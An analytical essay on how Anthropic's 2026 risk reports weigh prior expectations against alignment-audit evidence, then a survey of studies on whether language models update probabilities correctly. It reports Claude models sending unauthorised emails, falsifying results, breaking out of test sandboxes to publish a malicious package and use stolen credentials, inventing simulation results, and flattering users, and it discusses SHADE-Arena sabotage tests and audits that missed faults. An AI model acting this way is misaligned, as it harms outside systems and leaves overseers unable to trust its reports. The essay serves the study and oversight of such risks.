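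Anthropic says its argument from experience with an earlier model works only if that model was trained similarly to the new one, was not dramatically less capable, and had shown no significant warning signs under close study. These conditions are close to Yudkowsky's test for when to trust a base rate.

The evidence came from simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use, and outside testing. Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, sought login credentials too aggressively, and falsified results when a tool failed. Anthropic thought a simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained the overall pattern well. The finding of "no evidence" therefore includes a judgment about a likelihood ratio, namely that a merely overeager model would behave this way about as often as one with hidden goals.

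A clean assessment is reassuring only if a model with dangerous goals would probably have failed it. In Claim 3, Anthropic argues that it would have. Opus 4.6 still made careless errors, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident, so Anthropic doubts that it could have kept up a deception across so many tests. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence, but adds that the test could realistically have revealed a worrying ability. Anthropic is right to check this because, by Turing's result, a good score is evidence for the model only if a bad one would have been evidence against it. Anthropic did not trust the result of another test of deceptive ability because it concluded that the test had not drawn out the model's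 best effort.

Anthropic had also tried its auditing methods on models with planted faults. An automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had written into a model's instructions. It also rated four deliberately misaligned models as worse than their ordinary counterparts. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained as saboteurs and did not flag two that were not. By the earlier calculation, a clean result from an audit that caught 70% of bad models and raised no false alarms would count for about −5 decibans. But a brief manual review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four ordinary counterparts, and every model in these exercises was weaker than Opus 4.6, so the true weight could be much smaller than the detections suggest.

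An assessment can miss a dangerous goal even when the model isn't hiding it, if none of the test scenarios bring it out. Anthropic accepts that this can happen with "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in certain situations, and assumes that some rare forms remain undiscovered.

None of the three claims includes a probability. Suppose an optimistic reader takes "relatively unlikely" to mean 5% and "very unlikely" to mean 2%, while a cautious reader takes them to mean 30% and 10%. If harmless models always pass, and dangerous ones pass only by hiding their goals, the optimistic reader will conclude that a model that passes has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and the cautious reader will conclude that it has a 4.1% chance. Both readers accept the whole argument, but their final probabilities differ about fortyfold.

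### Where the prior and the evidence mix

Anthropic describes its prior as expectations based on evidence available before training began. By that definition, some of the material under Claim 1 does not belong there.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to have a positive character, with traits such as honesty and warmth, and counts this as a reason to expect good goals. But its evidence that the training worked is the alignment assessment, which appears again under Claim 2. If the assessment were worth −10 decibans and had already lowered the prior by 3, adding the two would count some of the evidence twice and make the odds of danger half what they should be. Claim 1 also includes case-specific evidence, because it reports how often Opus 4.6 itself exploited flaws in the grading of its training tasks. Anthropic found that this was not significantly more common than in earlier models, except for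 some overeager behaviour when the model operated a computer's graphical interface.

To support the claim that the training tasks were narrow, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking. It used this method because it had no satisfactory definition of "narrow". The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. These scores support the researchers' intuition, but they are not frequencies, because nobody has measured how often environments that score 18 produce power-seeking models. A model judge may also have such a strong prior that the details of an environment don't change its estimate.

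Claim 3 also relies on evidence from earlier models. When researchers tried to get Opus 4.5 to scheme, it was bad at doing so subtly. Anthropic does not consider Opus 4.6 a large jump in ability, so it infers that the newer model could not scheme well enough to undermine all the tests. The reference class of earlier models therefore helps set both the prior and the strength of the evidence.

Nearly every part of the argument involves Opus 4.5. It is the most important member of the reference class, and it also scored the training environments, graded parts of the assessment, and ran some of the monitoring. Anthropic's staff spent dozens of hours checking the grading by hand, but a hidden fault in Opus 4.5 would still weaken both the prior and the evidence.

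That kind of shared weakness raises the probability more than two separate ones would. Suppose the assessment works like the earlier audit that brought a 10% prior down to 1.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the prior should have been 50% and a separate 5% chance that the assessment is worthless. The probability then rises from 1.1% to 1.9%. If there is instead a 5% chance of a single fault that causes both failures, it rises to 3.8%.

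Anthropic does not maintain this separation when it assesses particular routes to catastrophe. For each of eight routes, it rates how much protection comes from the model's "lack of propensity" and how much from monitoring and other safeguards. The rating for lack of propensity combines the prior, the alignment assessment and the argument about hiding, and it is "strong" for three routes and "moderate" for five. Anthropic says that its prior expectations and its alignment findings are both "load-bearing" for most routes, but an overseer who came to distrust the assessment could not tell from these ratings which routes would then look dangerous, or how dangerous.

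### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered the whole company's activities and kept the same claims about sabotage. It added sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, none of which has a separate heading for prior expectations. Anthropic quantified the harm it was considering, sabotage that raises the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more, but did not give a numerical probability that such sabotage would occur.

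In April, Anthropic judged the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It now listed the prior among the evidence, as "background expectations". Past models are evidence in the ordinary sense, but listing the prior this way makes it harder to tell whether the same observation is used both in the prior and as separate evidence about the new model. The rating scale is also so coarse that the risk could rise and stay in the same category.

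In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card (the document it publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called the alignment risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". Readers could hardly have noticed the error without comparing the two passages, because neither term is specific enough to check against the evidence.

Weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August made "low" the official rating. It covered models up to 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. The report assesses three kinds of misalignment separately: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The second kind replaces the hidden goals considered in February, and Anthropic gives four reasons for doubting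 that its models have it.

| Reason | How unlikely it makes severe pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| 3.1 Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 Experience with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 The training used for these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All together | Very unlikely |

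Claims 3.1 to 3.3 correspond to the three parts of the prior in the February report, and Claim 3.4 gives the evidence. The argument about hiding now comes first, as the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. This split is better than February's because it shows the strength of each source separately, so readers can see that none of them alone supports more than "unlikely".

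"Very unlikely" has to come from combining the reasons, so it depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each reason alone would move someone from even odds to 20%. Four independent reasons would then lower the probability to 0.4%, but if all four were versions of the same reason, it would stay at 20%. The actual reasons do overlap, because the clean record of earlier models and the clean assessment are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour, which is the claim about covert capabilities.

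The wording suggests that between February and August, Anthropic's confidence in the tests fell more than its prior rose. In both months it concluded that hidden, pervasive misalignment was very improbable. But in February it thought Opus 4.6 "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding dangerous goals, while in August it thought strong covert capabilities only "unlikely". The comparison is rough because the two claims define the ability differently, and the overall rating also depends on known misalignment and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating, so the change was probably small and near the boundary between ratings.

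According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also said in the August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability. If a model just below a danger threshold and a model well above it both get top marks, the score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the assessor's prior.

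### The summer's incidents and the record of past models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

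According to Anthropic's later assessment, the instructions in each case told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

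The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its report on the finished model the next month without knowing about this case. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained the case, and Anthropic only later widened the search to about 481 million. Its February statement that it had seen no warning signs in its earlier models therefore covered only the records that people had examined, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely those checks were to detect a problem.

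The incidents contradict some claims in the February argument more than others. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal evidence, so these cases are weak evidence about hidden goals. But in February it had noticed overeagerness and aggressive pursuit of users' goals, and had judged such failures unlikely to contribute to any of the routes to catastrophe it considered. The summer's incidents were far more severe examples of the same tendency. Anthropic says they changed its view of how serious the consequences can be, but are not a new kind of misalignment. The incidents should therefore raise the base rate for reckless action a good deal, but the base rate for hidden goals only a little.

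The incidents should also lower trust in the audits. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditors had done well with planted faults but missed the severity of one that arose by accident. In February, Anthropic had also argued that the problems people encountered in its deployed models had generally shown up in earlier testing. The incidents happened during tests, so they do not directly refute this claim, but they make it weaker evidence that the tests cover what matters.

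The incidents also provide some observed frequencies, which vary enormously with the choice of reference class. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had reported similar behaviour by Mythos 5 in tests where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count.

| Runs | How often the model took harmful or unsanctioned action |
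|---|---|
| Security tests in Anthropic's first search | 6 in about 141,000 |
| UK tests of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43, or 21% |
| Mythos 5 in a simulated replica of its incident | About 80% |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the replica | About 30% |

The rows cover different models and count slightly different actions, but most of the gap between 1 in 23,500 and 80% probably comes from differences in the situations the models were in. Few of the 141,000 runs can have had both a working internet connection and a task with no solution inside the permitted area. The replica's rate is therefore a poor starting point for estimating risk in ordinary use, as is the average over all runs for an overseer who plans to let a model run unattended security tests.

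Even whether to expect improvement depends on how one interprets past results. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, had generally declined across its released models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier. A reader who extends this trend would expect the next model to do better, unless they think another outlier could occur.

In the August report, Anthropic says that OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face made it less confident in Claim 3.2, its argument from deliberately misaligned models. In effect, Anthropic put OpenAI's models in the same reference class as its own, which seems right if the two companies train their models in similar ways. Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts from the UK tests, so the "low" rating did not fully account for them.

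In February, Anthropic listed some events that would cast doubt on its report. Some are numerical, such as a new model with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena. These thresholds are useful because they specify when the reference class stops applying, and it is easy to tell whether a number has passed them. Another event was a model attempting an unexpected and egregiously misaligned action, after it had already been through an alignment audit, that substantially raised one of the listed risks. The summer's cases came close to that, but people can argue about whether breaking into an outside company raises the risk of sabotage, and at least one of the models was an unfinished version.

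### Claude's review and other readers

The August report includes about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A favourable review provides very little evidence about whether the models have hidden goals. Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment, and a model with hidden goals would have at least as much reason to approve the report as a model without them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Specific criticism is more useful because people can check any gap Claude points out in the argument, whatever Claude's goals are.

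For such a review to separate prior expectations from test results, Claude would have to state what it expected before seeing the results and how much each result changed that expectation. Anthropic would then need to test whether that statement was true. It had reason to be careful, because in July it had concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the model really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that conclusion after experiments in which stronger signs that the setting was real barely changed the model's behavior.

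In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz separates prior expectations from new evidence. Mowshowitz found some of the August revelations alarming but became moderately more positive overall, having already expected mistakes at least as bad and not having expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. Because the prior mostly accounted for the mistakes, the new evidence was Anthropic's candour. The update depends on a condition Mowshowitz states, that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst, which a reader outside the company cannot verify.

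### What METR's reviewers accepted and disputed

METR, which has seen more than most readers, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since a pilot in 2025. According to Anthropic, both METR and an internal stress-testing team agreed with its assessment of the level of risk in that pilot but doubted some of the argument and evidence. METR (2025) found the evidence clear and reasonably complete, and the reasoning mostly clear with a few issues, and it identified Claim 2 by number in discussing them. The layout at least lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while objecting to one step in the argument for it.

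For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. METR reviewed the 11 February version and the revised version Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in the February risk report, and expected Anthropic to change the public text. METR could not do this work from the report's layout alone, and its updated review drew on five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

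Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, because the model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's automated tests. None of the 16 believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. With a sample this small, up to about 17% of such staff could still disagree. A more serious problem is that no one knows how often a panel like this would have said no if the true answer had been yes. The 16 work at the same company and share much of their information, and their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

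A survey of this kind is not purely case-specific evidence either, because each answer combines experience of the model with a general expectation about how fast AI tools improve. Anthropic could have roughly separated the two, with very little extra work, by asking staff for their expectation before they used the model and again afterwards. To its credit, it called the case for ruling out this ability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

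METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly lightweight exercise based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Outsiders who see only a report can check whether its argument is consistent, but not whether its record of earlier models is complete, which is the part the January incident had undermined.

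Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Because Anthropic had judged the two questions separately, METR could agree about the risk and disagree about the threshold. This is weak evidence that dividing a judgment helps reviewers, since METR's reviewers had unusual expertise and access, and nobody has given similar reviewers an undivided report for comparison.

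### A threshold met on expectation

Five days after METR published that review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Under its safety policy, the threshold applies if AI has sped up progress enough or if the company expects it to. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

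An overseer can learn from this sentence, but not from the announcement alone, that Anthropic based its decision on an expectation about progress rather than on tests of current models. The decision would therefore stand even if someone discredited such a test. Evidence that progress was about to slow would count against it. There are good reasons to act on expectation here, since a warning could come too late to be useful if it were delayed until measurements showed the acceleration.

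The sentence leaves out how large a speed-up Anthropic expects and how confident it is. It also draws a debatable line between expectation and observation, because a company can observe its own overall rate of progress. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, published with the review, used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. One could describe much the same facts as grounds for an expectation or as an observed acceleration, just as one could treat the deaths in the Sally Clark case as part of the prior or as case-specific evidence.

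### A different burden of proof

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattack. A developer required to rule out a danger starts from an unfavourable prior and must find evidence strong enough to make the danger improbable. In its argument about hidden goals, Anthropic instead starts from a favourable prior and considers whether the test results give reason to change it.

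The rule suits abilities better than goals. A tester can watch a model fail a hard cyberattack problem, but no comparable test can show that a model has no hidden goal. But "cannot rule out" also combines prior expectations with test results. OpenAI might have expected a dangerous ability because of how earlier models had improved, or it might have thought the ability unlikely but had tests too weak to confirm that. Better tests would probably lead to release in the second case but might well not in the first. An overseer told only that OpenAI could not rule out the ability doesn't know which case applies.

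A developer that bases its prior on its own earlier models also has only a handful of cases to count, most of them closely related. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside a company might set up a deployment outside the company's control. If METR repeats the exercise with the same definitions, evaluators could start to draw base rates from several companies' models and include incidents that a single company would not have known to count.

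## Experiments on how language models combine priors and evidence

Claude models already grade parts of Anthropic's alignment assessments, and Claude reviewed the company's August risk report. Asking such a model how much of its judgment came from its prior only makes sense if it has a prior and revises it systematically. Researchers can test for this by changing what the model reads and recording how its stated probabilities change, without asking it to explain its reasoning.

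### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Suppose a model gives one candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and the only other candidate a 50% chance. If it paid $0.60 and $0.50 for tickets that each return $1 if that candidate wins, it would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whoever won. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody can construct a Dutch book from probabilities that obey the rules of probability.

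In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tried to construct Dutch books against three language models. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a broad event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question came in a fresh conversation, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario came in one conversation, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B.

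A model can make its probabilities consistent when it can see the ones it has already given, but it may not hold the same beliefs across conversations. If an overseer collects the prior in one conversation and the final judgment in another, the two may reflect different beliefs. If the model gives both in the same conversation, they will probably be consistent, but possibly because the model picked a prior that made them so.

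### The gain from reasoning and code

A model can give probabilities that are consistent with one another and still update them incorrectly on evidence. To test this, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six noisy experiments for telling them apart. A model read the prior, the results so far, and a full statistical description of the world, then gave a probability for each class. The worlds were fictional, so the model could not answer from memory, and the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from the same information.

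Their other task was the game Twenty Questions, with 40 animals to identify. The true likelihoods are unknown, so the researchers calculated the Bayesian answer from the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted each reply. This tests only whether the model's final probabilities follow from those judgments.

Five open models answered without reasoning first, and all did badly on both tasks. By the end of a game, they gave the true answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player's. On the protein task, the newer models often picked the right class but gave it far too much or too little probability, while the older ones did no better than guessing.

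Three of the five models can also reason at length before they answer. With reasoning on, their errors on the simple protein worlds almost disappeared, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. Reasoning helped less in Twenty Questions, although Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

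In a harder version of the protein worlds, the likelihoods had no exact formula, so the right approach was to estimate them by simulation. Models that could not run code recognised this, but sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given a Python environment, wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

The invented output looks just like the result of a careful calculation, so an overseer who reads a likelihood ratio in an AI-written risk assessment should ask for the code and its log. The success with Python supports Edwards's proposal to leave the multiplying to a machine, but these models received the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt. An AI evaluator would have to come up with them itself, which is the part that people find hard.

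### How many tosses a belief is worth

Li and colleagues studied a simpler problem in more depth. They used a coin with an unknown chance of heads, and measured both a model's prediction and the prediction's resilience, which is the number of observations it is equivalent to.

The experiments give a model its starting belief about a coin in several ways. A *record* lists every toss in order. A *summary* gives only the counts, such as 16 heads and 48 tails. A *told rate* is a source's estimate of how likely heads is, given along with the source's past accuracy. An *instruction* tells the model to assume a certain rate. In each case, the model then sees the same 16 new tosses, of which either a quarter or three quarters are heads, and estimates the chance of heads again.

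A Bayesian who starts with no view about a coin treats a record of 64 tosses and a summary of them identically. After 16 more tosses, the old rate should have a weight of 64/82 (78%) in the new estimate and the new tosses 16/82 (20%), so the old belief counts as 64 observations. The three largest open models gave the old rate a weight of only 50% to 65% and the new tosses 32% to 38%. Multiplying the 16 new tosses by the ratio of the old rate's weight to the new tosses' weight shows that the models' old beliefs counted as only 21 to 32 observations.

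Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight a Bayesian would give 20 to 53 tosses when they read a record, and 9 to 151 when they read a summary. The weight also depended on whether the question asked for the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance of heads on the next toss, as the table shows for four of the models. A Bayesian would score 64 in every cell.

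| Model | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test that needs no formula. For each of the six smaller models, which they ran on their own machines, they found pairs of cases in which the model gave almost the same estimate (within 2 percentage points) after a record and after a summary. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, moved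 both estimates by the same amount, but on only one of the two questions.

Suppose a model reads a summary of an audit in which 16 of 64 test runs were suspicious, and correctly estimates a rate of 25%. Then 16 more runs come in, and 12 of them are suspicious. Pooling all the runs gives 28 of 80, or 35%. A model that treated the summary as 9 observations would instead estimate 57%, and one that treated it as 151 would estimate 30%. An overseer who saw only the first estimate couldn't tell these models apart. No fixed correction would work either, because some models give too much weight to a summary and others too little.

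Nobody has run this experiment with real audits, which contain much more than counts. But audit summaries are common because few overseers can read thousands of transcripts, and many AI systems summarize their own earlier work in notes. The results suggest testing an AI evaluator by giving it the same audit once as full transcripts and once as a summary, adding the same new finding to each, and comparing how much its judgment changes.

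### Writing the counts down

The errors nearly vanished when Li and colleagues had three of the open models reason before answering. When the models answered directly, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses in a record and 16 to 107 in a summary. When they reasoned first, they gave them the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

In their written reasoning after the new tosses, the models nearly always wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a single proportion. Anyone could therefore have copied both the prior and the evidence from that reasoning into a report.

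The models had the most trouble with counting, and reached the right pooled answer in only 64% to 79% of cases after reading a record of 64 tosses, compared with 94% to 99% after reading a summary. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, and in 179 of them it gave the answer that matched its wrong count. The reasoning therefore seems to determine the answer in this task, and a reader can find the mistake by checking the count. For a model that reasons, a summary with correct totals is safer than a record, and it also took less than half as much text.

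The strongest proprietary models did better than the open ones, even with little or no visible reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning off for nearly all prompts, counted 64 tosses as 58 to 64, whether it saw a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons a little, counted them as 66. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, counted them as 67 to 72 when it saw a record but only 39 to 49 when it saw a summary. Frontier models may therefore have mostly overcome this problem for coins.

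Li and colleagues think that the smaller open models store no running total of the evidence and instead recompute it from the text each time. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from the part of the computation that produces the answer. The model had processed the later tosses with the first 48 in view, so it could have stored a running total. But the strength of its belief, measured in equivalent observations, fell to 29% of its earlier value, roughly what one would expect if the model could use only the 16 tosses still visible.

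In another test, researchers showed models a record of 16 tosses and added a pattern directly to their internal activity to shift their predictions away from what the record supported. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the shift survived a paragraph of irrelevant text but mostly disappeared after 16 new tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift survived new tosses at least as well as a belief based on real tosses did. If a developer uses this technique to make a model more cautious, checking its current answers will not show whether the caution will last.

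### A base rate without a count

In the coin task, the rate a model is told is the closest thing to a base rate in a risk report, because it is a percentage given without the number of cases behind it. The models differed widely in how much weight they gave this rate. When Li and colleagues asked about the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B did not revise the rate after 16 tosses, while five other models gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 observations. When the question was about the next toss, Llama did revise the rate, and the other five gave it 3 to 29 times less weight than before.

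Reasoning narrowed the range to between 3 and 9 observations, but the models still used different methods. After new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the rate it was told and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mixed the rate with the tosses, weighting the rate by the source's accuracy, about as often as it ignored the rate. All three methods are understandable responses to a percentage with no sample size. The three proprietary models gave the rate only as much weight as one or two observations.

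An AI evaluator told only that "the base rate is 20%" might therefore hold on to that figure through hundreds of tests or drop it after two. Counts such as "10 of 50 earlier models" are better because the evaluator can calculate with them. Telling it to assume 20% risks making it ignore the test results, since most models told to assume a figure kept it regardless of the tosses.

The models also have their own priors. When they had read nothing about the coin before the 16 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B answered as though it had already seen 887 tosses, and Qwen3.8-27B as though it had seen about 7. With a prior equivalent to 887 tosses, the 16 new tosses get less than 2% of the weight. An evaluator could easily mistake this low weight for a considered judgment that the tosses were uninformative.

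### Uncertainty about the audit itself

Real evidence often passes through something uncertain, such as whether an audit was valid. The law of total probability gives the rule for such cases. If the second evaluator thinks there is a 12% chance that the clean audit was worthless, the probability of dangerous goals should be

0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 20% = 4.2%

An evaluator that agrees with every number on the left but still answers "2%" has contradicted itself, and an overseer can detect this without knowing the truth about the model.

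*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this test to seven current models. One item is about whether a textile plant will close, given reports from news sources whose past accuracy the model can see. The model estimates the probability of closure, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probability of closure both if that source is careful and if it is careless. Each question is asked separately, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The gap is the difference between the model's direct estimate of closure and the estimate implied by its other answers.

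| Model | Average gap in decibans | Reasoning per answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.7 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.9 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1.1 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.6 | 1,100 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The gaps run from 0.08 to 0.37 in the original units, natural log-odds. Most of them are small. The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. For comparison, the evaluator who answers 2% instead of 4.2% has a gap of over 3 decibans.

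But the average gap varied widely between tasks. When a simple item stated every probability, no model's average gap was above about 0.25 decibans. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts, where the evidence was given in phrases such as "almost always correct". On these, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 2.8 decibans and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 3.5. Most safety evidence is more like these claims than the simple items.

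Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation in the answers from inconsistencies that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from random variation, which averaging several answers would reduce. Averaging would not remove Gemini's gap, which persisted across wordings. Subtracting a constant would not remove the persistent gaps either, because they went in different directions on different items.

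In all seven models, answers tended to be less accurate when there was a large gap between the model's direct answer and the figure built from its smaller judgments. Their error was two to five times that of answers with small gaps. Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. Still, the check takes only a few extra questions, and an overseer could use it to decide which AI judgments a person should look at first. A large gap doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, though. The figure built from smaller judgments was closer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

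### When the user has an opinion

An overseer, or a developer who wants a model approved, may also tell the evaluator what they think. The evaluator can reasonably change its mind if that person knows something relevant, so a shift towards the user's view does not by itself show sycophancy. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy by comparing a prompt in which the user holds a belief with one in which a named third person holds it. If the tested model shifts more when the belief is the user's, the paper counts the extra shift as sycophancy.

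In one study, six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. All six shifted their answers further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger. The extra shift raised the odds by about 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, nearly doubled them in Llama 3.2 3B and more than tripled them in Llama 3.2 1B. The method assumes that a user's opinion deserves no more weight than a stranger's. That assumption is debatable when the user has seen more of the case, but it is hard to see how the user's extra knowledge could justify tripling the odds.

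Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for a prior and for the likelihood of the evidence, then calculated from these the answer that Bayes' rule would give. Even before anyone stated an opinion, the models' final judgments typically differed from that answer, by amounts ranging from 20 percentage points in GPT-4o mini to 45 in Mistral 7B. The priors and likelihoods these models reported would therefore have been a poor guide to their final judgments.

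Sycophancy increased this error when the model had already moved its answer too far, and reduced it when the model had moved too little. This is mostly arithmetic, because the analysis covered cases in which the user's opinion pushed the answer further in the same direction, and an answer that is already too high gets worse if it rises. Across all cases, sycophancy changed the error by less than 6 percentage points in every model and sometimes lowered it, so an overseer who checks only the average error could miss a strong tendency to agree with the user.

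Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on answers consistent with its own priors and likelihoods. Its extra shift towards opinions attributed to the user rather than a third party fell by about 90%, but it also began to shift a lot towards third parties' opinions, which it had previously ignored. Its total movement towards the stated opinion fell by only a third.

### Why the results differ

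These studies seem to disagree about whether language models can update properly. Filbry and colleagues report near-perfect answers. Li and colleagues report large errors that disappear with reasoning, while Atwell and colleagues report large errors throughout. Potash finds no benefit from longer reasoning.

Reasoning has the clearest effect, because both Filbry's group and Li's tested the same models with and without it. Potash never switched reasoning off, but compared models that reasoned at different lengths, and different wordings of one question that happened to produce more or less reasoning. The findings are compatible. Some reasoning is much better than none, but more does not reliably help once a model has done the calculation.

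The task matters at least as much. Models did well when the prompt gave them numbers to combine, as in the simple protein worlds, the coin summaries and the fully specified items in Potash's test. They did worse when they had to work out numbers from words, opinions or an unexplained percentage. Reasoning did not settle how much weight to give a rate stated without its sample size, because the missing sample size cannot be calculated.

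Differences between models explain some of the rest. Most of the models in *BASIL* are small or old, and they mostly gave their probabilities directly, so its error rates are probably a poor guide to current frontier systems. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon handled long coin records well without reasoning, but none of the open models did. No study varied the task, the model and the reasoning together, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

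The disagreement between Filbry and Potash is harder to explain. Both asked their questions separately, but Filbry and colleagues found contradictions in more than half of their scenarios, while the best models in Potash's test were nearly consistent. Scoring explains part of the difference. Filbry counted Dutch books, which even a tiny mismatch can produce, while Potash measured the size of the gap. Potash's models were also newer, and the prompt contained everything they needed. Filbry's scenarios were about the real world, so models had to recall relevant facts and may have recalled different ones each time. An AI system's risk assessment would involve both information in the prompt and recalled facts.

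### Safety judges that keep their verdicts

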